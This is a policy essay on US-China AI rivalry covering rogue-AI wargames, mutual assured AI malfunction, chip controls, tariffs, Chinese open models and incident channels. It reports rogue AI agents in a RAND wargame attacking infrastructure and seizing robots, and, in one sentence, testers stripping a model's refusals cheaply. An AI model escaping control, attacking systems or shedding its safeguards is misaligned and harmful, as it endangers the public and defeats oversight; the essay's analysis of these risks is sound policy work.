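RAND's *Infinite Potential* report covers four runs of a wargame in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack and take control of robots, drones and critical infrastructure. It found that players wanted "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A response that suits one of these attackers could be disastrous if another was responsible. For example, bombing a server in China would be a poor way to stop an AI agent that had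 rented it.

A laboratory accident could cause the same confusion. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten further exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In the scenario, somebody designs a virus with AI and accidentally releases it, causing a pandemic. A real government facing such an outbreak might at first be unable to tell that it was an accident. Likewise, if the agents that attacked Hugging Face had instead broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe OpenAI's explanation.

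Chip controls may help a little here. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so slowing Chinese developers also delays when everyone else can download their models. But once a model is public, chip controls do nothing to identify its users. Governments can reduce the danger more directly by telling each other quickly about accidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reports that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents.

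### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argued that rival powers could deter each other from racing to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) wrote the paper. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

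Under this form of deterrence, a state that sees a rival making a bid for superintelligence concludes that its own survival is at risk, because the rival would either dominate it or lose control of the AI. It therefore sabotages the project, or threatens to. It might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then attack the data centre's computers, and bomb the building only as a last resort. Because each side expects this, neither makes a bid.

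The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is loose, because under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it acts before the rival's project succeeds. MAIM is closer to denial by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends ordinary denial, through chip controls, and recommends that the United States stay competitive. Both are hard to combine with MAIM, because they widen the American lead and MAIM works by threatening anyone whose lead grows too large.

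*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's with malicious software, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that states will sabotage weapons programmes they fear, but are poor evidence of deterrence. Iran continued to enrich uranium after the software had destroyed about a thousand of its centrifuges, and North Korea continued to build bombs. None of the three targets was a nuclear superpower.

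### Detection and red lines

Each side has to know roughly what the other is building. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that even a rival that can see a project may be unable to judge how dangerous the project's AI is.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily, and that security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to spy on them. They also say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is true, but a policy of sabotage makes each mistake more dangerous.

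Mistakes could be common even with good spies. Suppose an agency watches 50 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence. It recognises the dangerous project 90 per cent of the time and wrongly suspects each harmless one 10 per cent of the time. It can expect about five false alarms and at most one real one, so only about 16 per cent of alarms would be genuine. The agency could investigate further before anyone acted, but the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of mistaken intelligence about weapons programmes, even after years of inspections.

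The two sides also need a shared idea of what would provoke sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI advances in small steps, none as unmistakable as a missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs entirely without people. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections, and that rivals could agree on earlier lines if they had ways to check them.

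Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. But full automation of AI research would be harder to detect than a grid failure, because outsiders might not notice when people stopped making the research decisions at a laboratory. By late 2026, AI had already helped Anthropic double its speed of development, and a foreign spy agency would have had trouble telling how much further the company was from full automation. No government has publicly threatened to sabotage Anthropic over this, which suggests that MAIM does not yet describe how states behave.

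### Dispersed computing and escalation

Sabotage works best against a few large, fragile sites. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could spread training over many places, put data centres underground or rebuild them after an attack. Mazarr's essay summarises a 2025 commentary in which he and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

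For now, Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger technical argument about dispersal, because large training runs are still hard to split between sites. They add that protecting every site would be slow and expensive, which would hold a project back. In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper suggested that states might agree to keep their computing concentrated so that each could still disable the other's. It is hard to imagine an American president asking companies to leave their data centres vulnerable to China, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason.

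If developers learn to resist sabotage, MAIM becomes more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks.

The hardest problem for MAIM is how much damage the sabotage should do. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, and a rival's sabotage would work 90 per cent of the time. If the sabotage only ends the project, the state still has an expected gain of 10 from trying. To deter it, the sabotage would have to do just over 11 points of further damage. If sabotage works only half the time, that figure rises to 100. But the more damage the sabotage does, the more likely the victim is to retaliate. In 2018 the United States declared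 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Quiet sabotage is therefore too weak to deter much, and sabotage severe enough to deter could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. It would make the rival spend money on defences, steer it away from the riskiest methods and reveal its intentions. They also say that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. But they want early attacks to signal that the rival has crossed a line, and an anonymous attack is a poor signal because the victim might take it for an accident or blame a third country.

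In the commentary, Mazarr and his colleagues feared that constant suspicion would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr's alternative is for each power to promise not to attack the other's AI projects, watch them closely, stay roughly level and make its own society harder to disrupt. He would also disperse and harden data centres, which is the opposite of what MAIM requires. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes protecting the AI industry so that no rival can gain much by attacking it. Mazarr assumes that AI will improve gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough puts one country in control. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could produce such a breakthrough. Both positions are only theoretical, and so is Root's model, in which possible pre-emptive strikes make the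 race less stable.

### How denial could keep the peace

Two closely matched rivals may be more dangerous than a clear leader and a distant follower. A 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, supports this view, as do most of the race models in the previous section. By slowing the follower, denial could give the leader room to be careful. It could also make an attack by the follower less likely to succeed. In the example of a state that would lose 30 by acting and 100 if its rival gained a decisive lead, an attack with a 50 per cent chance of success makes sense once such a lead is more than 60 per cent likely. If denial cut the chance of success to 25 per cent, the attack would never make sense, even if the follower were certain that its rival would gain a decisive lead.

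History modestly supports this view. COCOM helped keep the Soviet Union behind in computing, and the superpowers never fought each other directly. Nuclear weapons are a more obvious explanation for that peace than computers, but the record at least shows that one superpower can deny another technology for decades without direct war. Since 2022 the United States has repeatedly tightened its chip controls, while Chinese and American leaders have met several times and made limited promises about AI. CNAS accordingly recommends that the United States stop its technology from helping China's AI development while opening diplomatic channels with Beijing.

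Sarah Kreps, also writing for Perry World House and RAND, shares the concern for stability but argues that developing AGI faster could strengthen stability by giving rivals a clearer picture of where they stand. On that view, the period of uncertainty is the dangerous time, and withholding AI could prolong it.

For denial to make conflict less likely, the lead must also be larger than the one the controls have produced. A rival years behind might give up the race, but one only months behind has good reason to continue and will also resent the controls. The leader must also be cautious, and its rival must believe that it is. Chinese leaders have heard Sullivan call for as large a lead as possible and President Trump declare that whoever wins AI wins. They could reasonably expect the United States to use a long lead to win, whatever American safety researchers hoped to do with the time.

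## When do security controls become protectionism, and what do they cost?

Governments sometimes give security as the reason for measures that mainly protect domestic companies, raise money or win concessions. The American ban on selling China the most advanced chips looks like a genuine security measure, but the US government's cut of the chip sales it permits is mostly a way to raise money. China's limits on foreign chips and rare-earth exports have mixed purposes, as do American proposals to restrict Chinese AI models. The costs so far are much smaller than the trillions of dollars that economists estimate the world economy would lose if it split into rival blocs.

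### Four tests

Governments mostly judge their own security needs. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a member restrict trade to protect its essential security interests, and leave it much of the judgement about what those are. In 2018 the United States taxed imported steel on security grounds, including steel from Canada and the European Union. A WTO panel ruled in 2022 that the tariffs broke trade rules, and Washington rejected the ruling. Four questions are more informative than the official reason:

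1. Does the measure name a specific danger, and would it reduce that danger?
2. Does it fall on allies as well as rivals?
3. Does it raise revenue or favour home companies?
4. Does the government trade it away for unrelated concessions?

No single answer proves that a control is protectionist, but the case is stronger when several answers suggest it. A control may have to cover friendly countries because smugglers route goods through them, and a government can sensibly lift a control in return for something that reduces the same danger, such as inspections.

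| Measure | Specific danger | Who bears it | Revenue or home advantage | Traded away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on selling China the best chips | Military use and hacking | Mainly China | Little, since it costs American companies sales | Partly, in 2025 |
| US share of permitted chip sales | None | Nvidia, AMD and their Chinese customers | Revenue | Officials bargained over the rate |
| US chip tariff of January 2026 | Reliance on foreign factories | All countries | Both | Tied to trade talks |
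| China's limits on H200 imports | Suspected backdoors, reliance on the US | American sellers | Helps Chinese chipmakers | Unclear |
| China's rare-earth controls | Military use | All countries | Some home advantage | Yes, in 2025 |
| House chairs' proposals on Chinese models | Several, some much stronger than others | Chinese developers and their American users | Helps American developers | No |

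### A fee for permission

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It reversed the decision after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). For the more powerful H200, the government's share rose to 25 per cent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that President Trump had first demanded 50 per cent and that Huang had countered with 15.

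Charging Nvidia a fee does not change how useful an H200 would be to the Chinese armed forces, and if the chip is harmless, there is no security reason to charge. The fee might reduce sales slightly by raising the price, but the licensing rule already limits the number of chips directly. The fee is not protectionism in the strict sense, since it falls partly on American companies, but it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its own security officials might want to refuse.

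The US government collects its money from chip sales to China through an import tariff that works as an export tax. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* notes that taking a direct cut of the sales had raised legal questions. The chips therefore have to travel from Taiwan to the United States first, where they incur a 25 per cent import tariff. Importers can usually reclaim such a duty when they re-export goods, but the presidential proclamation that created the tariff, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), rules out these refunds.

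The government's 25% share of Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China has not raised much. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government's share of that is $600 million, less than an hour of federal spending. Cameron reports that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s, some of them to companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. If all of them were sold at roughly $27,000 each, the government's share would be about $3.9 billion. Trump has also said that he considered taking a stake in Nvidia, which would give the government a further interest in the company's sales.

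### A chip tariff that spares most chips

The danger cited in the proclamation is US dependence on foreign chips. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs, so a war or blockade around Taiwan could cause a shortage. The tariff does little to reduce this risk because it exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies, consumer products and civil industry. Hsiao (2026) calculates in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026.

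The tariff falls mostly on chips that are passing through the United States to buyers abroad. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that it applies to covered chips intended for any customer outside the United States, whether in China or an allied country. Taxing these chips doesn't make America less dependent on foreign factories, because the chips are about to leave the country.

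A broader tariff would fit the stated danger better. The proclamation outlines one, with relief for companies that invest in American production, and Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that the commerce secretary wants to exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. Such exemptions would favour American factories more than American companies, since Taiwan's TSMC could qualify through its plants in Arizona. But the tariff would fall hardest on Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, whose help Washington needs for its chip controls. Data centres may also lose their exemption. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government was due to review the market for their chips by 1 July but had published nothing by late August.

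### China's restrictions

China also restricts imports of chips that Washington allows Nvidia to sell there. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At the same price as before, they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia sold under licence in its last quarter. This suggests that low H200 sales were due more to Beijing's policy than to weak demand from Chinese companies.

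In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied building any. Several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, which would be odd if officials seriously feared that the chips could be used to spy on them. Rationing makes more sense as a way to keep AI developers supplied while forcing them to buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers as well. This is protectionism, but it also has a security purpose, because Washington has repeatedly cut off chips that Chinese companies relied on.

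Rare earths are China's strongest means of retaliation. These metals go into magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. It cited their military uses, but the licences applied to every country, and carmakers including Ford and Suzuki had to pause some production. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which copied the American chip rules by covering goods made abroad. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence for some of these goods even if they were made with only tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths.

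Three weeks later China suspended the October rules for a year in a truce with the United States, which lowered some tariffs and suspended an export control. That makes it hard to believe that military use was the main reason for the rules. The same doubt applies to American controls, because in July 2025 Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets. The United States needs the magnets for weapons, so it had a serious reason to make the concession, but each such exchange makes it easier for the other side to dismiss the next security control as a bargaining move.

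### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had spent seven months collecting documents and briefings, mainly from three companies.

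IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the lawmakers' findings on American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot, but this became public only when an outside developer recognised the base model. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models.

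According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model site over a year, and the best American open model ranked tenth in a recent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. This summary covers about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages.

This is good evidence that the models are popular, but the chairs' claims that they are dangerous vary in strength. The report compares them to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove. DoorDash, however, estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The committees also accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

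The chairs are right that Chinese models can help hackers. Bot Mutiny reports that testers cut the refusal rate of the newest Zhipu (Z.ai) model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. But restricting American businesses would not stop hackers from downloading it. Flaws that affect the user are a better reason for restrictions. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, which would be a serious problem in software for a power station.

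The report makes 12 recommendations. The main ones, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, are to:

- build an American open-weight AI programme
- set a standard for tracing where models come from
- require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product
- keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
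- test Chinese models systematically.

Most of the proposals are narrower than the report's language about Beijing suggests. Airbnb could keep using Qwen for customer support, as long as it was not doing federal contract work. Labelling and testing would help buyers without favouring anyone if the government applied the same rules to American models. The ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work is harder to justify when the model runs on American servers and is not used for anything sensitive.

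The inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese AI models also has a commercial motive. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says that the committees examined whether American strategy offers companies an alternative to choosing between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, which is a question of industrial policy. In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts said that the inquiry was political and would raise American companies' costs. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the experts are probably right about costs, since low prices are one of the main reasons the companies chose these models.

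American industry is divided over open models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 letter on behalf of 179 company founders and members, which accepted tighter rules for models that a foreign adversary operates or controls, but not for public weights that Americans run themselves. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others also defended open models that week. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, argued against open models in Washington. They may be right about the risks, but they would also gain customers if cheap competitors disappeared.

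### Lost sales and duplicated spending

Huang told lawmakers that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. He wants to sell to that market, and his estimate covers all of it, including sales Nvidia would not have won. Nvidia's sales to China were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, when it could still sell the H20 there. Beijing's import limits also account for part of the loss.

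Losing sales to China costs Nvidia little when other customers are waiting. TSMC can make only so many advanced chips, and for most of the AI boom buyers elsewhere have wanted more than Nvidia could supply. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130 billion two years later, with the controls in force for most of that time. If demand elsewhere fell, losing the Chinese market would cost Nvidia much more.

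Studies of other companies' losses reached different conclusions. In 2024, economists led by Matteo Crosignani at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared affected suppliers' share prices with the wider market around each announcement of American export controls. They estimated that the controls had cost these suppliers about $130 billion in market value. A CSIS study from the same year found no harm to innovation across thirty chip companies. Both findings can be correct, because a company can lose market value without cutting its research. But a fall in sales may take more than two years to affect research, and neither study covers the tighter controls of 2025 and 2026.

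Tariffs could cost the United States more. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the technology lobby group CCIA, models a 25 per cent tariff on chips and servers with no exemption for data centres. The tariff would raise the cost of building a data centre by 15.6 per cent and put about $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. CCIA divides the $900 billion by five to get a loss of $180 billion a year, or 0.56 per cent of GDP.

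That figure probably overstates the damage. The 15.6 per cent implies that chips and servers make up about 62 per cent of a data centre's cost, and most of them come from abroad. Imports do not count towards GDP, so cancelling $180 billion of construction would directly remove only about $68 billion of American output, although the country would also lose the data centres' future output. CCIA's estimate also doubled between June and October, partly because companies' plans had grown, and many of those plans may fall through anyway.

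November's American tariffs on countries with excess factory capacity, one of the two measures that worried CCIA, left out semiconductors, which already had their own tariff, and IT equipment, according to Ahn (2026) in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*.

Countries also spend money on building what they could have bought. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems for tens of billions of dollars. National AI programmes are already larger, with the EU aiming to mobilise €200 billion and Saudi Arabia planning to spend more than $100 billion on data centres. Some of this spending is useful, since a Saudi data centre can serve customers who would otherwise have needed one elsewhere. The waste comes from training many similar models and from building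 where power is expensive, such as in Europe, where industrial electricity costs about twice as much as in the United States.

### If the world economy splits

The largest estimates come from models of a much wider break in trade. In 2023 International Monetary Fund staff estimated that the long-term cost of trade fragmentation would range from 0.2 per cent of world output if the split is limited to almost 7 per cent if it is severe. In today's world economy of roughly $115 trillion, that is between $230 billion and $8 trillion a year. When the estimates also included a split in technology, the loss reached 8 to 12 per cent for some countries.

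In a 2022 WTO working paper, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers simulate a world divided into an eastern and a western bloc, with and without trade barriers between them. In the model, companies learn from the foreign goods they buy, so when a country loses access to advanced suppliers, its own technology improves more slowly. Welfare falls by up to 12 per cent in some regions, and the poorest regions lose most because they had the most to learn from foreign suppliers.

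Both sets of figures assume barriers across large parts of trade, whereas the United States and China still sell each other a great deal outside advanced technology, so neither set estimates what AI controls cost. They are more useful as a warning about retaliation. If a chip rule leads to rare-earth controls, and those lead to tariffs on cars, the total cost can far exceed the value of the chips.

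### Could separate markets make AI less safe?

Separate markets could reduce shared testing. British and American government testers were able to examine Kimi K3 within days partly because Moonshot offers its models to foreigners. If Chinese companies sold only at home, or American companies could not use Chinese models, outsiders would have fewer chances to find flaws. Airbnb's engineers, for example, probably discover mistakes by using Qwen that a government laboratory would not.

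Incompatible standards would make the remaining tests harder to compare. DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about how far V4 Pro was behind American models, partly because they chose different tests. A similar disagreement over a dangerous ability would be much worse, since one government might require safeguards at a capability level the other considered harmless. Developers would also have to satisfy two sets of rules, which might divert resources from safety work to paperwork.

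Restrictions can also hide the use of foreign models by driving people to tools that nobody audits. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey suggests that people often ignore workplace bans on AI tools, though it was not about Chinese models. Anysphere did not advertise its Chinese base model when using it was legal, and a company like that would have more reason to hide the model under a ban.

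Gomes expects much less of this if people have a good supervised alternative. That supports the House chairs' most openly commercial recommendation. An American open model as cheap and capable as Qwen would help American developers and would also give companies a reason to comply with restrictions rather than evade them.

### Is dependence more dangerous?

The best argument for accepting these costs is that depending on a foreign country is dangerous too. A market that looks efficient in peacetime can give one government power over everyone else. China's rare-earth licensing stopped production at car plants thousands of miles away, and the June 2026 order cut off hospitals in allied countries from Fable 5.

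Protection is worthwhile up to a point. Suppose that losing access to foreign chips would cost a country $1 trillion, and that the chance of this happening in any year is 2 per cent. Removing that risk is worth up to $20 billion a year. A subsidy for local factories might cost less than that, whereas a tariff that reduced output by $68 billion a year would cost far more. If the chance were 10 per cent, the same tariff could be worth its cost, provided that it removed the risk. Much of the dispute about protectionism is therefore about how likely a cut-off is.

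Buying AI models abroad is often cheaper than building them at home. A country that can choose between American and Chinese models is in less danger than one with a single supplier, even a domestic one. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would not disable the copies of Qwen on Airbnb's servers.

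### What "sovereign AI" can mean

Most governments cannot choose between leading in AI and depending on others, because only the second is open to them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS finding that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States and China. They think smaller countries should stop treating sovereignty as all or nothing and ask which parts of AI they can control, and at what price:

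| Form of sovereignty | What it involves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Data centres under national control for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control of data | Legal power over national data and the right to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work |
| National models | Adapting open-weight models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
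| Testing and skills | People who can judge, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Training frontier models | Keeping pace with the leading laboratories | Billions of dollars, rising every year |

Woodward and Rogoyski consider the last of these out of reach for countries that start with little or no AI capability. Since 2020, the cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. A determined country could train something like last year's leading model, but it would have to spend more every year to stay equally far behind. They think the country would gain far more security by spending the money on basic network defences.

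Large budgets have not made countries independent either. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in the CNAS index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and had to accept limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

Running models domestically is much more realistic. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, and a comparable rack of Nvidia chips sold for about $3 million in 2025. Even a small country can afford several. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a foreign government could close a download site as easily as it could cut off access to a chatbot. A stored model is a fallback, though, and becomes less useful for defence as attackers get newer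 models.

Even a richer country like Britain depends on the United States for the best AI models. Britain has a respected AI testing institute, £2 billion for public computing and a supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts. A single leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can test foreign models and run and adapt open ones, but it needs an agreement with the United States to secure continued access to the best models.

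## What can rivals agree on, and how could they check it?

The United States and China have agreed to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, hold talks about AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not agreed to any limits on the AI either builds. Rivals can exchange warnings and simple safety methods with very little trust. A limit on training would require a register of chips, inspectors, and ways to check what the chips are doing, some of which nobody has built yet.

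### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the Biden administration never held a second round. In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in almost the same words, so there is little doubt about what they agreed to. But the statement does not cover conventional weapons or software that advises the people making the nuclear decision, and it gives neither side a way to check on the other.

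Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists saw the summit's new channels as promising but uncertain. US and Chinese officials held a first exchange on AI in September during their regular trade talks, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

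Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the results. The seventh item sets up a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the same dialogue and channel as China, but called the technology "super intelligence" and said both sides had agreed to the term, while China's list uses "AI" throughout. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as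 an effort to make stability more durable.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date, who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident. By early December neither government appears to have announced that the exchange had happened, though officials may have talked privately around the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Because the AI talks grew out of trade negotiations, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them.

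### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described what they had agreed about military AI, and AsiaOne quotes two versions of it. The first is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". The second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would violate the first version but probably not the second.

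China's account neither confirms nor contradicts this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention an agreement about military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms it, the understanding is best treated as one government's report of a conversation. The United States would have to change little to comply, since the Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012.

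At the same gathering, Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that he said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. After a joint meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A president can oppose worldwide rules and still want a few arrangements with China, but Trump's opposition to global rules makes a treaty with an international inspectorate unlikely while he is in office.

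The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the meeting, so tighter controls did not stop the leaders from talking. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The international bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews evidence on non-military AI and cannot make rules. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members.

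The International AI Safety Report is a separate review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. China is among the roughly thirty countries that nominated advisers. The US government supported the first edition, in January 2025, but declined to back the second a year later.

The national AI institutes have had a network since November 2024. Its founding members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain. They have tested the same models together and compared their methods. This is useful practice for joint testing between rivals, but China is not a member.

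China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, in July 2025. A year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the global South, according to Asia Times.

None of these bodies combines real powers with the full support of both governments. They could still help indirectly, for example by writing a common definition of a serious AI incident. Washington and Beijing would find it easier to adopt a definition from an international panel than from each other.

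### How much trust does each agreement need?

The less an agreement reveals about each country's AI, and the less a cheat could gain from it, the less trust it needs:

| Form of cooperation | What each side reveals | What a cheat could gain | Progress between the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | That something went wrong, and roughly what | Little | Agreed in September 2026, details unknown |
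| Shared safety methods | How the method works | Little, unless it also makes models more capable | Bessent expects exchanges on testing |
| Joint testing | Test questions and some access to models | Knowledge of the other side's weaknesses | None announced |
| Limits on use | Little, because inspectors could see little | A military advantage in a crisis | Nuclear pledge of 2024; wider pledge reported only by the US |
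| Limits on training | Chip stocks, data centres and workloads | Possibly a long lead | None |

The two governments made the nuclear pledge first, although it is almost impossible to check and other agreements would need less trust. Foreign inspectors will never get to examine the software in a nuclear command system, and even if they did, its owner could change it the day after they left. The wording would also allow a person to approve every recommendation within seconds. The pledge still has some value because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so neither has much reason to break it.

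Incident notices work for a similar reason. A government that has lost control of an AI agent wants its rival to know that any resulting intrusion was an accident. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

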